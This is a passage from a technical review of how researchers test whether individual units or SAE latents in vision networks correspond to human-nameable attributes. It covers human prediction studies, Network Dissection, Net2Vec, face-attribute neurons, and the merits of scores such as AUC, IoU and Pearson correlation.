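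The second task did involve the prototypes. Workers saw a whole bird and, for each part, four prototypes, each shown as one example image. They chose the prototype they thought the bird had. Across 406 birds, the majority was right 93.0%, 95.7% and 97.0% of the time for the three parts. Mishra and colleagues give 25% as the accuracy of guessing. An answer counted as right if the bird's species appeared among the five images closest to the chosen prototype. Workers could therefore succeed by matching species, or by matching colours, since the ten species include the Indigo Bunting, the Vermilion Flycatcher and the American Goldfinch. Guessing could also do better than 25% if a species appeared among the closest images of several prototypes.

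The third task came closer to testing activations. Workers rated from 1 to 5 how likely a part was to belong to each prototype, and Mishra and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's values. They report that the two largely agreed, but they averaged both over all images of a species before comparing them. This removed the variation between birds of the same species, which could have shown whether the workers and the model were responding to the same attribute or only distinguishing the same species.

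### Predicting activations from examples

If people can learn what a component responds to from its top-activating images, they should be able to predict its activation on new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on GoogLeNet (Inception V1), a convolutional network. Participants saw reference images with very high and very low activations, then chose which of two new photographs activated the component strongly. One photograph came from the top of the component's activation range and the other from the bottom.

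The ten participants in the first experiment were right 92% of the time with photographs as references, 82% with synthetic images from feature visualisation, and close to the 50% expected from guessing without references. The advantage of photographs surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had intended them as a simple baseline. A second experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between experts and lay people.

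Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly selected components with ones hand-picked because they looked particularly interpretable. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked components, but the difference was not significant. Showing only hand-picked components may therefore be less misleading than feared, at least for this task and network.

However, participants can predict correctly without knowing the right name for a component. Suppose the references for a stripe component are zebras at the high end and white mugs at the low end. A participant who thinks the component detects animals, or zebras, or strong contrast will correctly choose a tiger over a teapot. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants chose the right image, and could not tell how the participants had done it. Components with diverse reference images, or with features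 that did not correspond to human concepts, tended to be harder.

A more demanding test is to ask people which part of an image matters to the component. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activated a component of GoogLeNet and made two copies of each. They covered a square in each copy, placed in one to reduce the activation as much as possible and in the other to keep it as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. This is closer to a test of encoding, because a person who knows only that a component tends to activate on images of dogs can't tell whether covering the eyes or the ears will reduce the activation more.

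Participants without any reference images were right 60% of the time. They may have guessed that covering the main object would have a greater effect than covering the background. Accuracy was 67% with synthetic references and 66% to 67% with the other types, so reference images closed less than a fifth of the gap between 60% and perfect accuracy. One of the other types, photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, directed attention much as a heatmap would, but gave no clear advantage. The task was done by 323 crowd workers, and by the two lead researchers as experts.

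### Accuracy below the extremes

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel extended the original prediction task to nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 randomly chosen components, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets improved the result, and two recent architectures, ConvNeXt and ViT, did worse than GoogLeNet. Photographs again helped more than synthetic images. This was true even for a network trained to withstand deliberate changes to pixels, although synthetic images worked better for that network than for most others.

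The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks. The reference images remained the same, but the new images no longer came from the extremes of the component's range. They came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile. At the 99th percentile, accuracy with photographs had already dropped sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images was close to chance. Yet this is still a high activation: in a dataset of a million images, the component responds more strongly to only 10,000 of them. With photographs, accuracy fell further at lower percentiles. (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel did not test synthetic images there, since accuracy was already so low.)

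The harder task may have been unfair, because a component might respond to one thing in a small group of images with very high activations and to something else in the rest. The references would then be no help with the rest. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel looked for a separate peak of high values in the distribution of activations and found only a single peak with a smooth tail. They concluded that the component probably behaves similarly at very high and lower activations. But the attribute could still change even if the distribution is smooth, because the activations for two attributes can overlap. If it does change, that is itself a reason not to name a component by its top images alone.

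Performance on the easy task was also a poor predictor of how much accuracy would fall on the harder ones. So a component whose top images are strikingly consistent may be no easier to predict at ordinary activations than one whose top images are less consistent.

### Wider samples and independent raters

One remedy is to show images from the whole range of activations. Suppose raters find stripes in all of a component's top nine images, in 60% of images near the 99th percentile of activation, and in 12% near the 85th, compared with 10% of images in the whole dataset. "Stripes" then describes the component's strongest responses well but is almost useless for explaining its activations near the 85th percentile. Singla and Feizi suggest a limited version of this check, which extends the list of top images for as long as the last five show the same attribute as the first five.

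Images with low activations help too. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, participants who saw one top-activating photograph were right 73% of the time, while those who saw nine from the top and nine from the bottom were right 91% of the time. Both the larger number and the contrast contributed, and three participants said the bottom images were important to their decisions. If a component gives zero for most images, as SAE latents do, the "lowest" images are an arbitrary selection from the many that score zero. A better contrast would be images that resemble the top ones but have low activations, such as brown horses when the top images show zebras. Images that have the named attribute but do not activate the component are also informative, because a grid of top images leaves them out.

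Another safeguard is to have one person name the component and other people test the name on new images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, measures the usefulness of an explanation by how much more often people predict a model's behaviour correctly with it than without it. Photographs raised accuracy by about 40 percentage points in Borowski and colleagues' task, but by only 6 or 7 when people had to predict the effect of covering part of an image. Both experiments treated the images as the explanation. To test a name, raters should receive only the name, because otherwise they can match new images to the old ones and ignore the name.

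*Understanding AI from the Inside* also recommends measuring whether different people interpret an explanation in the same way, using Cohen's kappa or a similar score. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose two people judge whether each of 100 components has a clear theme, and they agree on 90. If each answers "yes" 90 times, they would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of components by chance, so kappa is only 0.44.

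Human tests are expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all roughly 7,000 components in GoogLeNet would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore introduces an automatic score for the interpretability of single components in vision networks, and reports that it correlates well with the human measurements. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes measures of how clearly a set of example images shares a theme and whether the set contains several distinct meanings. It compares these measures with human judgements in user studies. Since the measures use only the example images, they cannot detect a second meaning that appears only in lower-ranked images.

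For language models, researchers now automate the naming too. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard procedure: a language model writes a description of a component from the text that activates it. A model then uses the description to make predictions, and their accuracy is the description's score. Delphi, one of the two dominant systems, made this about 150 times cheaper than OpenAI's original version. *ScopeSAE* does not use such predictions. GPT-4o reads the top-activating passages, describes the latent and scores its interpretability in one response. The researchers compared GPT-4o's annotations with human annotations, but agreement between annotators who read the same top passages cannot show whether the description holds for weaker activations.

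## Comparing activations with attribute labels in natural images

A grid of top-activating images shows only a handful of a component's activations. When people have labelled the images, researchers can compare all the component's activations between images with an attribute and images without it. From 2014 on, several groups, including Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem, used this method to study attributes in networks trained without attribute labels.

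Comparing activations with attribute labels can test whether a single component matches an attribute, whether a few components match it in combination, or whether the layer as a whole merely contains the information. Papers often shift from one of these questions to another. *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization* (Guo, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) links filters to bird attributes taken from captions of CUB's photographs, and gives an example in which the answers differ. One filter may respond to both blue heads and black heads, so its activation alone doesn't reveal the colour. If another filter responds only to blue heads, the pair distinguishes the two colours, because a blue head activates both filters and a black head activates only the first. A classifier that reads every filter in the layer would also succeed, but its accuracy wouldn't show how many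 filters it needed.

### The best single unit for each of 85 animal attributes

In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks in Terms of Category-level Attributes*, Ozeki and Okatani (2014) ran the original Animals with Attributes photographs through a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They recorded the activations of the 4,096 units in the last hidden layer, called fc7, before the step that sets negative values to zero. For each unit and attribute, they drew one histogram of the activations for images with the attribute and another for images without it. They scaled both histograms to an area of 1 and measured the area $s$ of their overlap, which ranges from 0 when the unit separates the two groups perfectly to 1 when the histograms are identical. For each attribute, they kept the unit with the smallest overlap.

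Suppose half the images have the attribute, and someone who sees only the unit's activation guesses whether an image has it by picking the histogram that is taller at that value. If the histograms overlap by $s$, this person is wrong for a fraction $s/2$ of the images, so the accuracy is $1 - s/2$.

| Attribute | Overlap $s$ of the best unit | Accuracy on balanced images |
|---|---|---|
| Skimmer | 0.145 | 93% |
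| Hands | 0.286 | 86% |
| Stripes | 0.363 | 82% |
| Blue | 0.386 | 81% |
| Furry | 0.501 | 75% |
| Smart | 0.752 | 62% |
| Black | 0.774 | 61% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so a single unit predicts stripes quite well and smartness poorly. Visible attributes mostly rank above invisible ones, and "timid", "fierce" and "smelly" rank near the bottom with "smart". But the two best scores are for "skimmer" and "plankton", which describe how and what an animal eats, even though photographs of whales don't show their diet. Ozeki and Okatani point out that only sea animals such as whales have these attributes, so a unit could predict them by detecting blue or the ocean. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Ozeki and Okatani chose each unit from 4,096 candidates on the same images they used to score it.

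### Hands, stripes and black

To see what the chosen units respond to, Ozeki and Okatani displayed random images from the top 0.5% of each unit's activations, a pool of about 150 photographs. The "hands" unit responded to primates. Because the labels are per category and only primates have the attribute "hands", a unit that detects primates scores as well as one that detects hands. Ozeki and Okatani thought it unlikely that the unit was detecting hands.

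They were more confident about the "stripes" unit. Its top images contained zebras, raccoons, tigers and skunks, which have stripes but, as far as they could tell, no other visual property in common. This is better evidence than a grid of zebras would be, because skunks and zebras have very different outlines. However, all four animals also have strongly contrasting fur, the same confounder as in the six-image example at the start. The dataset includes dalmatians and giant pandas, which have contrasting fur without stripes, and the unit's activations for them would have helped show whether it responds to stripes or to contrast.

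"Black" has the worst score of all 85 attributes, although it is easy to see. Ozeki and Okatani attribute this to the labels. The table lists sheep as black because some sheep are black, so a unit that detects black correctly is penalised for its low activation on a white sheep. Even a perfect detector of black animals can score badly for this reason. If 40% of photographs from the "black" categories showed a black animal, compared with 10% from the others, the detector's two histograms would share 10% of their area at the "black" end and 60% at the other end. The overlap would be 0.70, almost as bad as the 0.774 that Ozeki and Okatani measured.

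Grey (0.767), brown (0.703) and white (0.675), also common and variable coat colours, did badly too, while red, orange and yellow all scored below 0.46. The errors for "blue" were instead false alarms. The unit responded to photographs of killer whales that did look blue, but the table does not list killer whales as blue.

Ozeki and Okatani then trained a linear classifier for each attribute on all 4,096 activations in the layer, using 40 of the animals, and tested it on the other ten. The classifiers were right for 96.1% of images on "hands", 88.1% on "stripes", 80.4% on "furry" and 67.5% on "smart". These accuracies are not on the same scale as the overlaps, and with only ten test animals, some may mean very little. The 99.9% for "flys", for example, could reflect that none of the ten flies. Accuracy on "black" was only 59.3%. If the problem had been that no single unit represents black,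 using the full layer should have helped more, so this result also suggests that the problem lies in the labels.

The layer also contained useful information beyond the 85 attributes. Ozeki and Okatani used people's ratings of how similar the animals were to match the full pattern of 4,096 activations to the ten held-out animals, and identified the right one 62.4% of the time. Lampert and colleagues had reached 40.5% with the 85 named attributes. The comparison is uneven, as Ozeki and Okatani acknowledge, because the earlier method used older, hand-designed image features. Their network's ImageNet training had also included 17 of the 50 animals.

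### Matching units to labelled regions

Labelling individual pixels avoids the problem with black sheep. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) merged five image collections into Broden, a dataset that covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels outline the region that shows the concept, but texture and scene labels apply to the whole image.

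Network Dissection treats each filter as an attempt to outline a concept. It finds the activation that the filter exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset, enlarges the filter's map to the size of the image, and marks every pixel above that threshold. If $M$ is the marked region and $L$ the labelled region, the score is the intersection over union,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|},$$

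with both sums running over all the images that have labels of the relevant type. Zhou and colleagues call a filter a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04. That is a low bar, since two equally large regions pass it when they share 8% of their pixels. For widespread concepts, however, it's a high one. A filter marks only 0.5% of positions, so it cannot pass for a concept that fills an eighth of the image area, even if every marked pixel is correct. Some of Broden's eleven colours, which together cover every pixel, may be that common.

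The threshold also affects which name a filter gets. Zhou and colleagues describe one filter that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses. When they marked more than the top 0.5% of positions, "brown" became the best match for both.

In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, human raters approved a person's description of what the filter detects for 194 of 256 filters (76%). In the first layer, they did so for 57 of 96 (59%). Of the 194 approved descriptions, 114 named objects, 23 named textures and 12 named colours. Raters also judged the names that Network Dissection had assigned automatically. For the last layer, 71% of their votes on these names were positive, compared with 91% for names written by people. For textures, the figures were 39% and 96%, so the automatic names were least reliable for attributes like stripes.

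Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the matches with concepts depended on the individual filters or only on the layer as a whole. They applied a random rotation to the 256 activations, which replaces each one with a weighted sum of them all. The rotation loses no information because it can be undone exactly, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In a related test, they rotated the features of a scene-recognition network and retrained its later layers. Accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without a rotation.

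This is strong evidence that AlexNet's own filters are much more likely to match a concept than random directions in the same layer. It also shows that you can't tell from a layer's accuracy whether its individual components match concepts. The match depends on how the network is trained. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, left accuracy about the same but made far fewer filters match concepts. A network trained to colourise grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colours as input.

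### How many filters an attribute needs

Network Dissection misses concepts that several filters represent jointly, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used the same Broden images to look for such combinations. For each concept, they trained a classifier on each filter's average activation in a layer. They then trained new classifiers on only the $F$ filters with the largest absolute weights, for values of $F$ from 1 to 128. Half of the test images contained the concept.

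Combinations of filters did better on average than single filters, by as much as fourfold even for colours. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, accuracy for most types of concept stopped improving at around 50 of the 256 filters, although scenes needed only about 15. When the task was to outline the concept instead of detecting it somewhere in the image, performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. A filter that Network Dissection identifies as a colour detector may therefore match that colour but be only a small part of how the layer represents it. Fong and Vedaldi also found that many filters contribute to several concepts, as the filter for blue and black heads would.

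### Reading face attributes from a single neuron

Face recognition allows a sharper test because CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, labels each image for 40 attributes. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) found that the best 10% of neurons in a face network were enough to achieve 90% of the performance on an attribute.

In *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, Diniz and Schwartz (2021) trained six copies of ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, to recognise people. They then trained small classifiers to predict each attribute from a full layer, one filter or one neuron. A neuron here is a single position in a filter's map, and a layer can have more than 800,000 of them. They shortlisted the eight most relevant neurons in each layer, chose the best on validation images and measured its accuracy on separate test images, which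 removes the advantage that Ozeki and Okatani's units had. For comparison, they retrained the networks to predict the attributes directly.

| Attribute | Best neuron | Best filter | Best layer | Network retrained on attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 96.2% | 96.4% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 96.1% | 96.7% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| Wearing hat | 96.3% | 95.1% | 97.5% | 98.9% |
| Brown hair | 64.2% | 67.3% | 74.0% | 86.2% |
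| Wearing necklace | 54.7% | 54.8% | 62.7% | 86.2% |
| Average of all 40 | 77.4% | 79.5% | 83.1% | 90.2% |

Diniz and Schwartz conclude that a few neurons hold most of the information about an attribute. Their evidence is convincing for "male". The accuracies for hats and glasses are harder to interpret, because few people in CelebA wear either, and the paper doesn't report the accuracy of always answering "no". If 5% of the test faces had hats, always answering "no" would be right 95% of the time, and a neuron that missed 60% of the hats could still reach 96% if it produced few false positives. For brown hair, the retrained network was much more accurate, which shows that the photographs contain information that the classifiers could not extract from any layer of the original network.

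They also averaged the 100 faces with the highest activations and the 100 with the lowest for the neurons that best identified eyeglasses. The glasses did not always appear in the high-activation group, because some neurons signal an attribute with a low activation. The top-activating images for such a neuron would show faces without glasses, and a researcher who saw only those images might miss its connection to glasses.

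*Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020) seems to contradict all this. It examined the 512 units in the top layer of another face network, which had 101 layers. A classifier that used all 512 units correctly identified gender for 91.1% of 22,248 faces, while always answering "male" would have been right for 57%. Gender had a statistically detectable effect on 71.5% of the units, but it accounted for only 0.45% of a unit's variance on average and 4.1% at most.

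The correlation is the square root of that share, so it was about 0.2 for the best unit. If the activations for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.2 means an overlap of 0.83 on Ozeki and Okatani's scale and an accuracy of about 58% on balanced images. That overlap is worse than for any of their 85 attributes. Identity explained 69% of the variance in an average unit. Parde and colleagues conclude that single units in this layer have no meaning in isolation, and that directions across the whole layer carry the meaning.

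The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Parde and colleagues had 512 candidates in one layer, while Diniz and Schwartz searched hundreds of thousands of neurons in many layers. Like Parde and colleagues, Diniz and Schwartz found that a few neurons in the last layers did much worse than the full layer for most attributes. They suggest that neurons there specialise in identifying people, which spreads the information about an attribute over many neurons. A network can therefore contain a neuron for gender without having one in the layer that produces its final description of a face.

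### Attributes at different depths

Ozeki and Okatani repeated their search in earlier layers, taking each filter's maximum activation as its value. "Blue" was already easy to detect in the first layers, while detection of "hands" improved sharply with depth, and "stripes" fell in between. "Smart" and "smelly" were hard to detect in every layer. No attribute became harder to detect in deeper layers.

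In the face networks, Diniz and Schwartz found that accuracy for pale skin and several similar attributes fell with depth. Brightness, blur and the position of the mouth vary between photographs of one person, so ignoring them helps a network trained to recognise that person. Whether a layer contains an attribute therefore depends on the network's training task as well as the attribute's complexity.

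Shopping data gave a similar picture for colours and a stranger one for the last layers. In *Automatic Attribute Discovery with Neural Activations*, Vittayakorn, Umeda and colleagues (2016) collected about 173,000 clothing listings from Etsy, an online marketplace, and treated the 250 most frequent adjectives in the sellers' text as possible attributes. For each word and unit they compared the histogram of activations for listings with the word, $P^+$, with the histogram for the rest, $P^-$:

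$$S = \sum_x \left(P^+(x) - P^-(x)\right) \log \frac{P^+(x)}{P^-(x)}.$$

This divergence is 0 for identical histograms and, unlike the overlap, has no upper limit. Colour words such as "orange" and "green" had their largest divergences in the early layers of an ImageNet network, while words such as "romantic" and "elegant" had theirs in later layers.

Vittayakorn and colleagues also measured how visual people found each of 100 words. Five annotators compared each pair of listings, one with the word and one without it, and chose the listing that fitted the word better. A word counted as more visual if they more consistently chose the listing that contained it. Divergences in the middle layers correlated best with these human scores, and those in the last layers correlated negatively. One reason may be words like "genuine", which mostly appears in "genuine leather". A unit that responds to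 leather separates the "genuine" listings well, but nobody would call genuineness a visual attribute. A unit selected for one visible attribute can also respond to another that occurs with it. In a second dataset, the units selected for "shorts" highlighted bare legs.

In the same experiment, Vittayakorn and colleagues trained classifiers for the words, using either the 100 highest-divergence units or all 9,568 activations, and checked whether the words with high accuracy were also the ones that people found visual. The correlation was 0.76 with the 100 units and 0.74 with all the activations. After they retrained the network on clothing categories, the correlation fell to 0.66 with 100 units and rose to 0.76 with the full set. So 100 units can be enough to tell visual words from others, but retraining the same network can change that.

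### Current vision models

The networks in these studies are now old. Much of the recent work uses DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained without labels, or CLIP. It also tends to examine learned directions, especially SAE latents, instead of units. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes a dictionary of over 32,000 such directions in DINOv2. They are spread across many units, and some come in opposite pairs that seem to form the two ends of one scale. For CLIP, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that the original units are polysemantic, while some SAE latents capture attributes such as blond hair in CelebA. The evidence for those attributes is top-activating images, which have the weaknesses already described.

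*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) scores how well each feature in DINOv2 captures a broad category that contains narrower ones. None of the 61,440 original features passed even the lower of two thresholds, 0.75, and SAE latents reportedly did better. Six of 491,520 random vectors passed, a rate that predicts fewer than one success among 61,440, so this result doesn't show that DINOv2's own features are worse than random directions. It does suggest that, at least for this type of concept, they lack the advantage over random directions that AlexNet's filters had. The study also fits linear classifiers to the full set of SAE latents and compares their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images with that of other ways of adapting the model. Both tests use object categories rather than attributes such as "striped".

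For small groups of features, researchers now use sparse probing, which is closely related to Fong and Vedaldi's method. *DB-KSVD* (2025) applies it to dictionaries of 4,096 features learned from DINOv2. For each ImageNet class, it selects the few features whose mean activation in that class most exceeds their mean activation in the other classes, then trains a logistic regression on them. This selection rule can miss features that a classifier needs. In Guo and colleagues' example, recognising black heads requires the filter for blue and black heads together with a negative weight on the blue-only filter. The blue-only filter is less active for black-headed birds than for other birds, so the rule would leave it out. Fong and Vedaldi's rule, which ranks filters by the absolute size of their weights, would be more likely to keep it.

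Many studies of vision SAEs measure whether the latents are sparse, nearly orthogonal and good at reconstructing the original activations, rather than whether they match human attributes. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether such measures are a reasonable substitute. They adapted the automatic naming procedure from language models to DINOv2 and two other image encoders. A captioning model describes each image patch in words. A language model uses the descriptions of five top-activating images to name the latent, then predicts its activation on each patch of five more top-activating images and five random ones. The latent's score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations.

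The standard measures correlated neither with this score nor with one another, so none of them, however convenient, can replace a comparison with labels. The new score also has limits, because half of its test images come from the top of the latent's range, where prediction is easiest. Chiaburu and colleagues call for more tests against known answers, and some researchers have returned to human annotations, as in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026).

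## Which score to use, and how high chance can push it

Researchers have measured the match between a component and an attribute by histogram overlap, intersection over union, classification accuracy and correlation. The same activations and labels can look like a nearly perfect match on one score and a mediocre one on another. Any of these scores can come out high by chance when a researcher picks the best of thousands of components.

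### Scores as functions of two lists

Oikarinen and colleagues wrote the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies in a single form. For component $k$ and attribute $t$, $a_k$ lists the component's activation on every image in the probing dataset, and $c_t$ lists the attribute's value on every image. A score is a function $s(a_k, c_t)$. They compared 18 such functions. Some use the activations as they are, and others first convert them to 1 for the top few percent of images and 0 for the rest. Most of the earlier studies had used one or two scores and typically gave no reason for their choice.

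Because of this form, two attributes with identical labels on every image get identical scores from all 18 functions. In the six-image example at the start, no score could distinguish "striped" from "high contrast". A good score can still distinguish a correct name from one that is too broad or too narrow for the same images.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six photographs: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A hypothetical component activates only on the dogs and the cat, so its correct name is "pet". Their example uses three scores, and the table adds Pearson's correlation.

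| Proposed name | Recall | Precision | IoU | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

Recall here is the share of the component's active images that have the attribute, and precision is the share of the attribute's images that activate the component. (Researchers who think of the component as a detector for the attribute swap the two terms.) Recall is perfect for "animal", and precision is perfect for "dog" and "cat". IoU is perfect only for "pet". The correlation with "animal" is undefined because every image has that label, so the label doesn't vary.

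Showing people a component's top-activating images and asking whether a name fits them amounts to measuring recall. The raters never see images with low activations, so if the component responds to pets but not to bears or flamingos, they can't tell. However many of them agree, the result supports the name "animal" as much as "pet".

### Removing labels and adding them

Oikarinen and colleagues tested all 18 scores for this kind of bias by taking components with a suitable name and damaging the labels in two ways. In the missing-labels test, they removed each positive label with probability one half, which makes the attribute too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they gave positive labels to randomly chosen images until the number of positives roughly doubled, which makes the attribute too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on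 a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of components in every version of the tests.

They ran the tests on real components from vision and language models, including networks trained on ImageNet and CUB, and on simulated components that matched an attribute perfectly. Then they compared the scores on components whose function is known, such as the final-layer unit trained to respond to zebras. They scored every pairing of a component with a name and checked whether the correct pairings ranked above the wrong ones. They summarized the ranking with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 when every correct pairing outranks every wrong one and close to 0 for guessing. AUPRC is also one of the 18 scores being compared, so the table uses it both as a score and as the measure of how well each score ranks the pairings.

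| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added | Ranking of known names (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| AUC, attribute predicts activation | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.765 |
| AUC, activation predicts attribute | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.757 |
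| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.722 |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.695 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.085 |

The percentages are for real components. Only the first five scores passed. F1 and IoU always rank names in the same order because $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1 + \text{IoU})$. Pearson's correlation did best on known names, with an average of 0.8765. One likely reason is that it uses the activations directly, while F1 and IoU need a threshold, and no single threshold suits every component. Spearman's correlation replaces the activations with their ranks, so for a rare attribute it depends mostly on the order of thousands of images that neither have the attribute nor activate the component.

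Adding the same constant to every activation changes the cosine similarity, even though it doesn't change which images activate the component most. These tests did not reveal this defect. Pearson's correlation avoids it by subtracting the mean first.

The random labels correspond to ordinary mistakes. If a component responds to both stripes and printed text, "stripes" misses half of what activates it, as in the missing-labels test. If a component responds only to flying birds, "bird" is too broad, as in the extra-labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the second test with real broader categories instead of random extra labels and got essentially the same results. They consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a score to be reliable. They also warn that most of the units with known names were in the final layer, and that these may differ systematically from the hidden units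 researchers usually want to explain.

### A rare attribute

Most of the failures occur because the scores handle rare attributes badly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show stripes. A component has an activation of 1 on those 50 and on 50 images of printed text, and 0 on the other 900. Half of the images that activate it have no stripes, so "stripe detector" describes at most half of what it detects.

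AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a simple meaning. It is the probability that a randomly chosen striped image has a higher activation than a randomly chosen image without stripes, with ties counted as half. A striped image beats 900 of the 950 others and ties with 50, so

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{900 + 0.5 \times 50}{950} \approx 0.97.$$

For Pearson's correlation, the formula for yes/no attributes applies. The mean activation is 1 with stripes and $50/950 = 0.053$ without them. The share of striped images is 0.05, and the standard deviation of the activations is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.3$. The correlation is therefore

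$$r = \frac{(1 - 0.053)\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}}{0.3} \approx 0.69.$$

The two scores give different weight to the 50 images of text. AUC counts them among the 950 images that lack stripes, and they make up only 5% of that group. The correlation divides by the spread of the activations, and the text images account for half of the activations that create this spread. The gap widens if the attribute is even rarer, as in the last column below, which has five striped images and five images of text among the 1,000.

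| Score | 50 striped, 50 text | 5 striped, 5 text |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, activation predicts attribute | 0.974 | 0.997 |
| Accuracy | 0.950 | 0.995 |
| Difference in mean activation | 0.947 | 0.995 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.688 | 0.705 |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| AUPRC | 0.550 | 0.505 |
| IoU | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In both columns, exactly half of the active images are striped. The first three scores still approach 1 as stripes become rarer, because the images that are easy to get right far outnumber the rest. The remaining scores all stay well below 1. The histogram overlap that Ozeki and Okatani used has the same problem as the first three scores, because it scales both histograms to the same area. It would be 0.05 in the first case, which looks like almost perfect separation.

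AUC can also be computed in the opposite direction, using the attribute to predict whether the component is active. The images of text do lower this version of the score, which is only 0.75 in the first case. However, it barely changes when an attribute is too broad. A paper that reports "AUC" therefore needs to state which list it treated as the truth.

AUC correctly measures how well the component ranks striped images above others, and it may be the right score for a researcher who wants to find striped photographs. But a name for the component has to account for all the images that activate it, and an AUC of 0.97 gives a misleading impression of how well "stripes" does so.

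### Samples that are half top images

Labelling every image takes a lot of work, and most images don't have a rare attribute. Many studies therefore compute a correlation on a small sample, half top-activating images and half random ones. The automatic naming score for DINOv2 described above uses such a sample.

Oikarinen and colleagues tried this with 25 images from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random images. Pearson's correlation, the best score on the full dataset, failed on this sample. It decreased for only 60% of real components when the researchers added extra labels, and its result on known names dropped from 0.877 to 0.661, slightly below recall's result.

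For example, if a component activates on one image in 1,000, the extra-labels test marks another one in 1,000 as having the attribute. A sample of 25 random images has only a 2.5% chance of including any of these extra images, so in nearly every sample the correct name and the overly broad one have identical labels and scores. The top-activating half doesn't distinguish the two names either, because the label is correct for those images under both.

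Studies can still oversample high activations safely if they weight each image to undo the oversampling. An image that is 100 times more likely to appear than in a uniform sample should count for a hundredth as much. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used any of the scores that pass their tests. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) asks raters about images from the whole range of activations for two vision models. It chooses the most informative images by importance sampling, a method of this kind, which reduced the cost about 30-fold compared with uniform sampling. A statistical model of the raters' errors cut the number of ratings needed by roughly another factor of five. Cost is therefore a much weaker reason than it was for judging only top images.

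Synthetic images create a different problem because the labels are incomplete. A researcher may use 50 pictures generated from the prompt "striped" as positives and an existing photo collection as negatives, but some of those photographs will contain stripes. Studies that do this tend to use AUC or the difference in mean activation, which tolerate missing labels. For the same reason, these scores cannot show that a name is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall from human ratings, then combining them into F1.

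### The best of 4,096 units

Even a score that passes both tests can be high for a component that has nothing to do with the attribute. If activations and labels are unrelated, the correlation over $n$ independent observations averages zero, but individual values scatter around zero with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

In a dataset with labels per category, such as AwA2, the relevant $n$ is the number of categories, because more zebra photographs don't help show whether the component tracks stripes across categories. AwA2 has 50 categories, so the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{49} = 0.14$.

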